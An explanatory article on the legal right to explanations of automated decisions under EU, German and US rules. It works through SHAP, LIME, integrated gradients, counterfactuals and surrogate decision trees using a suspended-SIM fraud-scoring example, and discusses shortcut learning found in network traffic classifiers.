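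Schebitz writes that the judgment brings clarity but also higher hurdles, whereas Pfitzer thinks it makes the claimant's proof considerably easier. They are probably comparing it with different earlier rulings. The Dresden court had not required proof of harm, but six other higher regional courts had demanded more than the Federal Court now does. A claimant need only show that the agency sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision about a contract followed soon after. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless the agency rebuts this. A person refused a phone contract minutes after a credit check no longer needs to know how the operator makes its decisions.

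Hubrig (2026) welcomes this presumption in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, comparing it to inferring lightning from thunder. But she objects that people can now look into the scoring only after they have lost a loan or a flat, which turns a right of self-determination into a tool for limiting damage. The GDPR's text mostly supports the court, although the words "at least" in Article 15(1)(h) leave some room for her reading, and an error in someone's data is easier to correct before a refusal than after.

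Germany has since supplemented the GDPR with a provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes it as the country's first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring and says that it makes the transparency requirements more specific.

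### Phones on credit

The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), fills part of the gap that Hubrig describes. National laws implementing it apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can obtain human intervention from the creditor. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic, risks and significance of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer may also state their point of view and request a review.

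The right in Article 18(8) does not depend on a refusal or on a decision made by software alone. Under the GDPR, those conditions can decide the case. In proceedings that reached Austria's Supreme Administrative Court in June 2026, a mail-order company could automatically deny customers payment by instalments or invoice if their credit score was too low. The lower court had treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a precondition for the credit agency's duty to explain, according to the text on gesetzefinden.at (2026). That question does not arise under Article 18(8), and the consumer can ask the creditor directly instead of a credit agency they may never have heard of.

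The Directive covers many handset purchases but not phone service itself. Deferred payment counts as credit, so a customer who pays for a phone in 24 monthly instalments normally has the right, even if the instalments are interest-free. The Directive does not cover sellers that give customers up to 50 days to pay, with no interest, charges or third-party credit. The limit is 14 days for large companies that sell online. The Directive also excludes phone rentals with no obligation or option to buy, and contracts for continuing services paid for as they are provided, so CK's €10 contract would not have qualified unless it included a handset on credit. Tariffs that include the price of a phone in the monthly fee are harder to classify, because the customer may not see a separate debt.

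Germany's implementing act, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225* (2026), follows the wider scope. Its new definition of a consumer loan excludes, among others, loans from employers and loans secured only by a pledged object, but not small or interest-free loans. Lenders must also tell borrowers clearly when they have used automated processing of personal data to personalise an offer. These rules don't help the courier, because the SIM was suspended over suspected fraud, not debt.

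### A notice inside the network

The US rule on blocked calls requires much less information, but the caller's side receives it much faster. Phone companies there use analytics software to identify probable illegal robocalls from calling patterns, and they block some calls before they ring. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, requires a company that does this to notify the caller's side through the same signalling that sets up the call.

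Internet-based phone networks use the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), in which the receiving side answers a call attempt with a numbered code. Code 603 normally means that the person called has declined. A fuller version, SIP 603+, means that the network blocked the call because of analytics, and it includes contact details for challenging the block. In February 2025 the FCC ordered that 603+ be the only code used for this purpose on such networks, with compliance due in March 2026. It had previously also accepted plain 603, which callers could easily mistake for a person declining the call. FCC rules also require the blocking company to provide a free, single point of contact for complaints and to give the caller a status update within 24 hours.

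A blocked caller learns that software was responsible and whom to contact, but not which calling pattern caused the block. That would clearly fail the test in *Dun & Bradstreet*. But callers receive the notice without having to ask, and it goes to companies as well as private individuals. It is most useful to callers with equipment that records the codes, such as call centres. A plumber using an ordinary mobile phone may notice only that the call failed, and if the network only labels her calls as spam, she receives no code because the calls aren't blocked.

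The GDPR allows much more time. A controller has one month to answer an access request, and may take two more if requests are complex or numerous. An adequate explanation on the first day would help the courier more than an excellent one after a month without a phone. An operator is free to include the explanation in the message that announces the suspension.

### Two notices for the suspended SIM

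The following table sets a typical vague notice beside one that would probably satisfy the Court. Each column reads downwards as one letter.

| Notice that fails | Notice that probably passes |
|---|---|
| We have suspended your SIM card because our system detected unusual activity. | Our software suspended your SIM card today because it gave the card a fraud score of 0.9. It suspends every card that scores 0.8 or more. No employee looked at your case first. |
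| The system takes your usage data and our fraud prevention criteria into account. | The software used three facts about the past month. You made 20 calls a day on average, three quarters of your calls went to new numbers, and you changed handset twice. Our average subscriber makes 5 calls a day, a quarter of them to new numbers, and keeps the same handset. |
| For security reasons we cannot give further details. | The number of calls counted most (0.4 of your 0.9), followed by the calls to new numbers (0.3) and the handset changes (0.2). If you had made fewer than 15 calls a day, or fewer than half of them to new numbers, or had kept the same handset, we would not have suspended the card. |
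| For more information, please see our terms of use. | If a figure is wrong, or there is an ordinary reason for it, please call us. An employee who can lift the suspension will review your case. |

Every statement in the vague notice may be true, but the courier cannot tell from it which data the operator used or how to respond. The fuller notice identifies the data, explains the ratings by comparison with an average subscriber, and gives the weighting, so the courier can respond with a repair receipt and an account of the job.

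An operator's fraud team would reasonably dislike the fuller notice, since a real fraudster could learn from it to stay below 15 calls a day. The operator could leave out the threshold and the sentence about staying below it and still have a decent chance of complying, because the Court only suggested describing how different data would have changed the result. It could perhaps also replace the three contributions with a ranking. Leaving out the handset changes would be much riskier, because the courier would not know about one of the three facts that led to the suspension. If the operator considers even that fact a secret, it has to put its case to the data protection authority or a court.

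## How a single decision is explained

An operator needs to know how much each input added to the fraud score before it can tell the courier that the number of calls counted most. It can read these contributions directly from a three-term formula. A random forest of several hundred trees has no such terms, so the operator needs a separate method to calculate the contributions, and common methods can produce different figures for the same decision.

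A *feature* is one of a model's inputs, and a *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined an additive attribution as a starting value plus one contribution per feature, with a total that approximates the model's output. They showed that six existing methods fit this definition. Positive contributions raise the output, and negative ones lower it.

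### What a Shapley value averages

The best-known attribution method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the joint winnings of a group of players according to what each one contributes. For a model, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this person's score and that of a comparison group. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

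where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the person's own values and all the others have the comparison group's values.

The formula is easier to follow as a procedure, which starts with the comparison subscriber's record and replaces its values with the courier's, one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. The procedure is repeated for every possible order of the features, so three features require six rounds. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all the orders. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive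 Feature Attribution*.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution has three properties they consider desirable: the contributions add up exactly to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature makes at least as much difference as before in every combination. They named the resulting values SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The theorem applies only after somebody has chosen v(S), and with it the comparison group, so it does not prove that SHAP gives the one correct explanation.

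### The suspended SIM, input by input

The courier is compared with the average subscriber, who makes 5 calls a day, a quarter of them to new numbers, has no handset changes, and scores 0.2. Changing the calls to the courier's 20 raises the score by 0.3, to 0.5. Changing the share of new numbers to 0.75 adds 0.2, and the two handset changes add another 0.2, bringing the score to 0.9. Making the changes in any other order gives the same increases, because the formula adds its terms, so these increases are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.7, the difference between the courier's score and the average subscriber's.

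For any linear formula whose features vary independently of each other, Lundberg and Lee show that no averaging is necessary:

contribution = weight × (value − average)

An operator that instead quotes the formula's three terms (0.4, 0.3 and 0.2) is in effect comparing the courier with an unused SIM.

The order in which features are switched matters when they interact. Suppose the operator adds a bonus of 0.1 for anyone who makes at least 15 calls a day and sends at least half of them to new numbers. The courier now scores 1.0, and the average subscriber still scores 0.2. The bonus appears when the second of the two features switches to the courier's value. Calls switch second in half of the orders and new numbers in the other half, so each gets 0.05. The formula gives the same result for calls. The sets that contain new numbers but not calls have weights of 1/6 (new numbers alone) and 1/3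 (new numbers and handset changes), which add up to 1/2, and half of 0.1 is 0.05. The contributions become 0.35, 0.25 and 0.2.

The equal split is a fair way to account for the bonus, but the courier cannot tell from the list 0.35, 0.25, 0.2 that part of the score came from a combination, or that avoiding either half of that combination would have removed the whole bonus. A random forest can contain many such combinations, so its SHAP values depend partly on this rule for dividing their effects.

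### Compared with whom

Now compare the courier with business lines, which in this example average 20 calls a day, a quarter of them to new numbers, and no handset changes. They score 0.5. The original formula, without the bonus, gives these contributions:

| Input | Compared with the average subscriber | Compared with business lines |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per day | 0.02 × (20 − 5) = 0.3 | 0.02 × (20 − 20) = 0 |
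| Share of calls to new numbers | 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.2 | 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.2 |
| Handset changes | 0.1 × (2 − 0) = 0.2 | 0.1 × (2 − 0) = 0.2 |
| Total | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

The courier's record, the formula and the suspension are unchanged, but the largest contribution has dropped to zero. The operator could truthfully write in one letter that the number of calls counted most, and in another that it counted for nothing. A subscriber who receives only one of these letters, without the comparison behind it, would reasonably think it gives the reason for the suspension. But it only answers a narrower question, such as why the operator suspended this SIM and not an average one.

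People normally explain things to each other by answering "Why P rather than Q?", even if nobody mentions Q, according to the research that *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on. *Do not explain without context* (2021) has an example from a football dataset. A goalkeeper's reflexes rating of 82 raises his predicted market value a lot compared with all players, raises it less compared with other goalkeepers, and lowers it compared with the best goalkeepers.

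The operator has some reason to prefer the comparison that makes the suspension look most obvious. *The Explanation Game* (2019) proposes that the person receiving the explanation should choose the comparison. A comparison with business lines would probably be more useful to the courier, because it shows what distinguishes this SIM from others that also make many calls. But a courier on a consumer tariff may not know this comparison exists, so in practice the operator has to offer it. The letter should at least name the group its figures use for comparison.

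An explanation can also depend on how the software picks the comparison records. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) compares four ways of doing this. Random records, representative records and the full training data produced very similar explanations, while records that would have received the desired outcome produced a quite different one. The last option suits non-technical readers, since the explanation can take the form "compared to a perfect candidate, your income was lower". *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) also recommends it, because such records resemble the person and are easier for them to reach.

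With the bonus restored, the choice of comparison group also changes how credit for the combination is divided. Business lines already make 20 calls a day, so compared with them, the whole 0.1 comes from the number being new. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets ½ when compared with (0, 0), but the second gets all the credit when compared with (1, 0).

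Versions of SHAP also differ in how they treat features that tend to occur together. Suppose that, in the operator's records, people who make 20 calls a day always send three quarters of them to new numbers, and vice versa. One version fills in a missing feature from the comparison group without regard to the other features, which gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 as before. Another version fills it in with the value expected from the known features. Either of the two linked features then reveals the other, so they share their joint 0.5 equally and the result is 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2.

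Even if the fraud formula ignored new numbers, the second version would still give them half the credit for the calls, because they predict the calls. A letter based on it could name data that the model never used, although the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure *actually* applied. The version that ignores such links seems better for a legal explanation, though it has to score combinations that no real subscriber may have. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP, the standard SHAP software for tree models, supports both versions, so an operator should check which one it is using.

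Most SHAP software estimates the average from a random sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) finds that explanations of the same decision can differ because of this sampling, the choice of comparison records and randomness in training the model. An operator that runs SHAP twice on the courier's record could therefore produce two slightly different letters.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) does not need a comparison group in the same sense. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed the method, which explains a decision with a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one only near the case being explained.

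To explain the suspended SIM, LIME would first make thousands of altered copies of the courier's record, for example one with 18 calls a day and 70 per cent of them to new numbers. It would run every copy through the fraud model and note the score. It would then weight each copy by how close it is to the real record, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is a width the user sets. A copy at distance σ counts about 0.37 times as much as the original, and one at twice that distance about 0.02 times. Finally, it would fit a linear formula to the weighted scores, usually with a limit on the number of features. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation.

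The fraud score here is already linear, so the fit recovers its weights of 0.02, 0.4 and 0.1. These are rates of change per unit, but they are easy to misread as a ranking. The share of new numbers appears to matter twenty times as much as the number of calls, because a share cannot exceed 1 while calls run into the dozens. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this problem by switching parts of an input, such as the words in a text, on and off. If "off" means the average subscriber's value, LIME also returns 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 for the courier, but it then uses a comparison group.

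The width σ can matter just as much. When the bonus applies, every copy in a narrow neighbourhood also gets it, so the bonus raises the fitted formula's constant and is not reflected in any of its weights. A wide neighbourhood includes copies without the bonus, so the weights on calls and new numbers increase. Both formulas describe the model correctly at their own scales.

Lundberg and Lee object that LIME makes such choices by rule of thumb, so its contributions need not add up to the score. In the example with the bonus, if LIME gives equal weight to all eight ways of switching the three features on or off, its fitted formula gives the courier 0.975 instead of 1.0. Lundberg and Lee found the only weighting of the combinations that makes the same regression return exact Shapley values, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

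### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. A neural network's gradients are quick to calculate because training normally uses them too. But the gradient at the courier's record fails as an explanation wherever the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though it alone changed the output.

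Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline record to the real one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, x is the person's record, and x′ is the baseline, which serves the same purpose as the comparison group. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the person's record. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, which takes 20 to 300 runs of the network. The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′) if F is continuous and has gradients almost everywhere.

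With the average subscriber as the baseline, the SIM formula has the same gradients all along the line, so the result is again 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The method fails when the bonus is included, because the bonus appears in a single jump and the score has the same slope on either side. The contributions still add up to 0.7, although the gap is now 0.8.

A random forest consists entirely of such jumps, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would be useless for the random forests that Hegde and Shah found most effective against telecom fraud. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) left the method out of their comparison in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* for the same reason, because they were explaining XGBoost, which adds together the outputs of many decision trees.

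Integrated gradients can also disagree with SHAP when the model is smooth or continuous. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credits the input of 1 with the whole result, because that input is the smaller one all the way from the baseline. Shapley values divide the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". The following table shows how the three methods differ. For SHAP and integrated gradients, it compares the courier with the average subscriber.

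| | SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it calculates | Average change as the person's values replace the comparison values | Weights of a linear formula fitted near the person's record | Gradients added up from a baseline to the person's record |
| What the user must choose | Comparison group | What counts as near | Baseline |
| Models it suits | Any, with fast versions for trees | Any | Those with gradients, mainly neural networks |
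| Result for the SIM formula | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.02, 0.4, 0.1 per unit | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Result with the bonus | 0.35, 0.25, 0.2 | Unchanged in a narrow neighbourhood | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, which omits the bonus |

Attribution methods often give very different explanations on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings of the features). These disagreements aren't necessarily errors, because methods that make different comparisons can disagree even when each calculates its own quantity perfectly. Measuring which explanation is closer to the model is a separate problem.

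### The smallest change that keeps the SIM active

A counterfactual, a nearby input that would have produced a different decision, needs no contributions at all. The Court of Justice has suggested explanations much like this. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) turns the idea into an optimisation. The model stays fixed, and the software searches for a new record x′ that makes the following as small as possible:

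λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the new record, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d is the distance between the new record and the real one. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The method calculates the distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far customers typically are from the median, and adding up the results. A change in a feature that varies widely between customers therefore adds little to the distance. Using this distance also tends to produce solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to explain.

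Suppose customers typically differ from the median by 4 calls a day and by 10 percentage points in their share of new numbers. If more than half of all customers keep the same handset, the median absolute deviation for handset changes is zero. The software can't divide by zero, so the operator has to set a scale by hand, such as one handset change. Each candidate must bring the original score of 0.9 below 0.8. If the calls are whole numbers and the shares are whole percentages, the candidates compare as follows.

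| Changed record | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 14 calls a day | 0.78 | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 |
| 49 per cent of calls to new numbers | 0.796 | 26 ÷ 10 = 2.6 |
| No handset changes | 0.7 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 |
| One handset change | 0.8, still suspended | Does not qualify |
| One handset change and 74 per cent of calls to new numbers | 0.796 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |

The last row is mathematically the smallest change, but probably the least helpful one to tell the courier. One fewer handset change brings the score exactly to the threshold, and a tiny change in calling habits then moves it across. If the operator had counted a handset change as two units instead of one, a change in calling habits alone would have been closest. Which change is "smallest" therefore depends partly on the operator's choices, just as SHAP values depend on the comparison group it chooses.

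A search can also return records that nobody could have. For example, a SIM with no calls but with three quarters of its calls going to new numbers would score 0.5 and stay active. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) limits the search to changes the person could make. The search finds the easiest action within a feasible set, which excludes changes to features marked as immutable. If no feasible action changes the decision, the search proves that the person has no way to change it. The courier cannot make fewer calls or stop calling strangers without giving up the job, so the courier could change only the handset. If that phone had to be replaced, the courier could have done nothing to avoid the suspension, and only a human review would help.

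Counterfactuals and attributions can seem to contradict each other. Compared with business lines, the courier's calls contributed nothing to the score, yet the SIM would have stayed active if the courier had made 14 calls a day. This is because the attribution compares the courier with a group, while the counterfactual depends on the threshold instead. An operator that sends both should probably explain this difference so that customers aren't confused.

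### Which counterfactual to give

The courier could receive any of at least three simple counterfactuals, and the operator may prefer the one that is hardest to dispute. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking as disclosing one explanation while withholding others that would be better by an agreed criterion. The paper finds that an outside auditor has difficulty detecting this even in a minimal setting. One reason is that a different random seed can produce a substantially different counterfactual even when the operator is not cherry-picking. The definition is useful only if there is a criterion, so an operator should decide in advance how it will choose, for instance by always including every input that could have changed the decision on its own.

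*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* also recommends giving several different counterfactuals, because a single one may concern data that the person cannot change. It warns that a counterfactual that changes somebody's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant. In an example with law school data, the counterfactuals changed the race of Black students but not of white ones.

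*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) goes further and would let people query the model themselves, several times if necessary. This would help the courier, whose natural defence is that both handset changes came from one broken phone and should count as one. A single query would show that this gives exactly 0.8, so the SIM would stay suspended. The courier would have to argue that neither change should count, or produce evidence about the calls as well.

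Such queries only help people who have some idea of what evidence to look for, as the same paper acknowledges. Each answer also reveals more about the model, which would help a real fraudster. A reasonable compromise might be to allow a few queries about the customer's own record, with an employee on the line.

### Computing time and network deadlines

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every possible set of features. That means 8 sets for the SIM formula and more than a million for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey consider the exact calculation infeasible in general at roughly 20 features. Software therefore relies on sampling or on the structure of the model. TreeSHAP gives exact values for tree models, and its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

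Basaran and Dressler (2025) report in *XAI-on-RAN* that the xApps that steer phones between cells have control loops of about 10 to 100 milliseconds. They tested explanations on a working 5G network with a neural network that forecast the download speed of a phone on a mobile robot. The forecast took about 5 milliseconds. Integrated gradients with only five steps, combined with a mechanism built into the neural network, added 2.8 milliseconds, for a total of 8.1. SHAP with 16 samples, timed offline, would have added about 15 milliseconds. The total of about 20 milliseconds would fit many loops but not the fastest.

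Traffic monitoring has a stricter time limit. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a limit of 0.1 milliseconds per flow for a software monitor, which allows 10,000 flows a second on one processor core. Its classifiers needed between 0.009 and 0.037 milliseconds per flow, which leaves little time for an explanation.

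*XAI-SDN* (Ahmad, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that detects distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, and attaches SHAP values to its alerts. A random forest classifies each flow from 88 features. If the estimated probability of an attack is at least 70 per cent, TreeSHAP calculates each feature's contribution and the alert goes to a security dashboard. Across a sample of flows, the most influential features were bytes per second, the destination port and the number of packets marking the end of a connection.

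Classification took 0.0165 milliseconds per flow, and each explanation of a flagged flow took another 0.5. In the benchmark, 99 per cent of the flows were attacks, so explanations cut the system's capacity from 60,606 flows a second to 1,953. At the same speeds, the system would handle about 46,500 flows a second on a quiet network where it flagged 1 per cent of them. The explanations therefore slow the system most during an attack, when it has the most work to do.

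The alerts also deserve some caution. The false alarm rate was 0.05 per cent on the original test split but averaged 5.77 per cent over ten random splits, a figure Ahmad and colleagues consider more representative. False alarms come with SHAP values too. Perin and colleagues warn that an attribution shows what influenced a decision but not whether the decision is reliable enough to act on automatically, and they want a confidence estimate alongside it.

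The type of model can matter more than the explanation method. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) ran TreeSHAP on intrusion detectors for connected household and industrial devices. A single explanation took about 126 milliseconds for a random forest and 3.3 milliseconds for XGBoost. For 5,000 explanations at once, the random forest needed almost 12 minutes and XGBoost 1.5 seconds. XGBoost also had the better detection results overall, but the random forest raised the fewest false alarms, and its explanations changed less when Tolay altered the inputs slightly.

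| Test | Model | Decision alone | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basaran and Dressler | Neural network | 5.2 ms | 2.8 ms (integrated gradients), about 15 ms (SHAP) |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Random forest | 0.0165 ms | 0.5 ms (SHAP) |
| Tolay | Random forest | 14 ms | 126 ms (SHAP) |
| Tolay | XGBoost | 0.27 ms | 3.3 ms (SHAP) |

Explanation times for the two random forests differ by a factor of about 250. Differences in hardware, batch size and tree size may account for some of this, so an operator cannot rely on published timings and has to time explanations on its own model.

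Explaining fewer decisions can save computing time. Tolay tested rules that select cases for explanation, such as uncertain ones. On data with equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows, the rules saved 28 to 32 per cent of the computing time while covering about 90 per cent of the attacks that the detector had missed. The savings were much smaller when most of the traffic was attacks.

An operator can also consider a logic-based method, which finds a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani compared such a method with SHAP on alerts from three 5G datasets. Its explanations were shorter and more consistent within each type of attack, and they included all the features that SHAP ranked highest. For the courier, the set would contain all three inputs, because fixing any two would still allow a score below 0.8.

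None of these deadlines applies to the suspended SIM. Even the slowest explanation in the table takes a fraction of a second to calculate, so an operator that suspends a few hundred cards a day could explain every suspension overnight on an ordinary computer. To explain the courier's, it needs the inputs from the time of the decision, the version of the model that ran, and the comparison group. If it keeps only the score, it may be unable to reconstruct the explanation when the courier asks for one a month later.

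## How a whole classifier or controller is explained

The courier's letter explains only one suspension. To learn how the model treats everybody else, or whether it relies on something unrelated to fraud, the operator's fraud team can build a *global surrogate*, a simple model that imitates a complex one across the whole range of its inputs. LIME also fits a simple model, but only for inputs close to one person's record.

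The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a decision. The operator runs a large number of subscriber records through the fraud model, notes which SIMs the model suspends, and trains the tree to predict those outcomes. The tree learns from the model's decisions, not from confirmed fraud cases, so it also copies the model's mistakes, as the fraud team intends.

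Suppose the tree for the SIM formula has three tests and predicts a suspension if a SIM makes at least 15 calls a day, sends at least half of them to new numbers and has at least one handset change. It correctly predicts the courier's suspension and the average subscriber's working SIM. But a telephone fundraiser who makes 40 calls a day from one handset, all to new numbers, scores 1.2 and is suspended, while the tree predicts that the SIM will stay active. In the formula, a very high value for one input can make up for a low value for another, and a tree needs many more tests to reproduce that. The small tree gives the fraud team a fair first picture of the model, but the team could not use it to explain the suspension to the fundraiser.

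### Turning a neural controller into a tree

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents Metis, which builds decision trees that imitate neural networks controlling parts of a computer network. Imitating a controller is harder than imitating a classifier, because each action the controller takes changes the situation it faces next.

1. **Collecting decisions.** The neural network runs as usual, and Metis records each state together with the action taken. A tree trained on these records makes some mistakes, which lead to states that the neural network would have avoided and for which the tree has no examples. Metis lets the neural network take over from those states, adds its actions to the records and trains the tree again. It repeats this until the tree stays close to the neural network's course.
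2. **Resampling by importance.** An ordinary tree algorithm treats every recorded decision as equally important. Metis gives more weight to decisions where a wrong action would be costly.
3. **Pruning.** Metis removes branches that add little accuracy for the complexity they bring.
4. **Deployment.** The operator can run the tree in place of the neural network.

In the second step, the chance of drawing a state s from the records is proportional to

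V(s) − min Q(s, a′)

V(s) is the total reward expected from state s if the neural network stays in control. Q(s, a′) is the total expected if the controller first takes action a′ and the neural network then continues, and the minimum over a′ is the value for the worst action. Suppose a phone is about to leave its cell, and the expected reward is 10 with the neural network in control but only 2 after the worst action, a difference of 8. For a phone between two equally good cells, the values might be 10 and 9, a difference of 1. Metis would draw the first state eight times as often, so the tree gets the urgent handover right even if it sometimes makes mistakes on the other one.

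Meng and colleagues tested the trees on Pensieve, which chooses the quality of each few seconds of a streamed video, and AuTO, which schedules traffic in a data centre. Pensieve's tree had up to 1,000 leaves (possible end points) before pruning. With 200 leaves, it gave viewers an average quality of experience less than 0.6 per cent below that of the original network. AuTO's tree performed less than 2 per cent worse than the original network and made decisions about 27 times faster.

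These percentages measure how well each system performed, not how often the tree and the neural network chose the same action, which is called fidelity. Two controllers could serve customers equally well on average while treating a particular phone differently. This difference is harmless if the operator deploys the tree, because the tree then makes the decisions and anyone can read its exact calculation. If the neural network keeps making the decisions, the tree is only an approximation, and a letter based on it might not describe the actual calculation.

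The trees were most useful to engineers. Pensieve's tree showed that the quality of the previous video segment mattered most, and changing the neural network to reflect this improved viewers' experience by 5.1 per cent on average. Pensieve also hardly ever chose two of the six quality levels. In a test on a steady connection where the second-highest level was always the best choice, Pensieve chose it 0.4 per cent of the time and otherwise switched between the levels on either side. The tree copied this behaviour, but when Meng and colleagues added more examples of the neglected levels to its training data, the new tree did about 1 per cent better than the original neural network.

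A tree with 200 leaves is still a lot to read, and the illustration of Pensieve's tree shows only its top four layers. Metis is also unsuitable for neural networks with a memory of earlier inputs, because a tree uses only the current ones. Meng and colleagues give intrusion detection as an example.

### Classifiers that learned the wrong thing

Surrogate trees have done more to discredit network classifiers than to explain them. Trustee, a tool from 2022, extracts a small tree from any trained classifier, along with a summary report. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem found with Trustee. The very good results reported for a model that distinguished VPN traffic (connections through an encrypted tunnel) from other traffic turned out to depend on a quirk in how the dataset had been put together. Such a pattern, called a *shortcut*, predicts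 the right answer in the data at hand but has no real connection to that answer, so the model fails elsewhere.

Beltiukov and colleagues used Trustee to find shortcuts and then collected better data. Their platform, netUnicorn, generated harmless traffic and password-guessing attacks against a web service on a university campus. They trained four types of model on this traffic, including a random forest and two neural networks, using 84 features per flow. Then they tested the models on similar traffic between commercial cloud providers. They scored the models by F1, which is 1 if a detector finds every attack and raises no false alarms.

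All four models scored 1.0 on the campus data but only 0.56 to 0.66 in the cloud, where most errors were false alarms. Trustee produced a tree for each model, and every tree first tested whether the packet's time-to-live was 63 or less. Time-to-live is a counter that each router lowers by one, so it indicates how many routers a packet has passed. Nearly all the computers producing harmless traffic on campus had the same value because of the network's layout, and the models had learned to treat any other value as an attack.

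Beltiukov and colleagues also applied LIME and SHAP to 100 randomly chosen flows, and both ranked time-to-live first in all 100. They considered this consistent with a shortcut but not enough to prove one. That may be overcautious, since the result is a strong hint, but a ranking doesn't show whether the field decides the outcome almost by itself. The tree does show this, and it also gives the value 63, so they knew what to look for in the campus network.

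They then collected the data again with a wider mix of computers. The new trees began with a different shortcut, the amount of data the server was initially willing to receive, which should be only weakly related to an attack. For the third dataset, they slowed down the attack tool and increased the amount and variety of harmless traffic.

| Dataset | First test in the tree | F1 on campus | F1 in the cloud |
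|---|---|---|---|
| First | Time-to-live | 1.0 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Second | Server's initial receiving window | 0.97–1.0 | 0.61–0.78 |
| Third | Average size of the segments sent to the server | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

The third models did slightly worse on campus and much better in the cloud. Collecting more data in the original way never raised the cloud score above 0.82. Deleting the time-to-live field from the first dataset gave scores from 0.55 to 0.87, depending on the model. The last trees contained no obvious shortcut, but Beltiukov and colleagues do not claim that none remained. When they attacked with a different password-guessing program, the average score fell to about 0.85, then recovered to 0.93 after they retrained the models with traffic from both programs. A tree can therefore look sensible to an expert and still describe one attack tool better than it describes attacks in general.

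Researchers also keep finding shortcuts in ISCX VPN, a public dataset from 2016 that many studies of encrypted traffic use. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) described each flow by its source port, destination port and protocol. Ports are numbers that direct traffic to the right program on a computer. On average, 87 per cent of these combinations occurred with only one application, such as Skype or Netflix. A computer usually picks a new source port for each connection, so the number tends to identify one recorded connection rather than an application. A model can use it to get the right answer if packets from the same connection are in both the training and the test data, which the way many studies split the data allows.

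Cherepanov and colleagues then trained a model on only the two ports and the sequence number, a counter that keeps a connection's data in order. It identified the application with 93.3 per cent accuracy. A neural network that could read the first 600 bytes of each packet, except the internet addresses, reached 93.6 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 50 per cent when they hid the ports and counters in the test data. But the same type of network reached 91 per cent after retraining without those fields, so it had found other clues. These could be real characteristics of the applications or further shortcuts, and accuracy alone does not show which.

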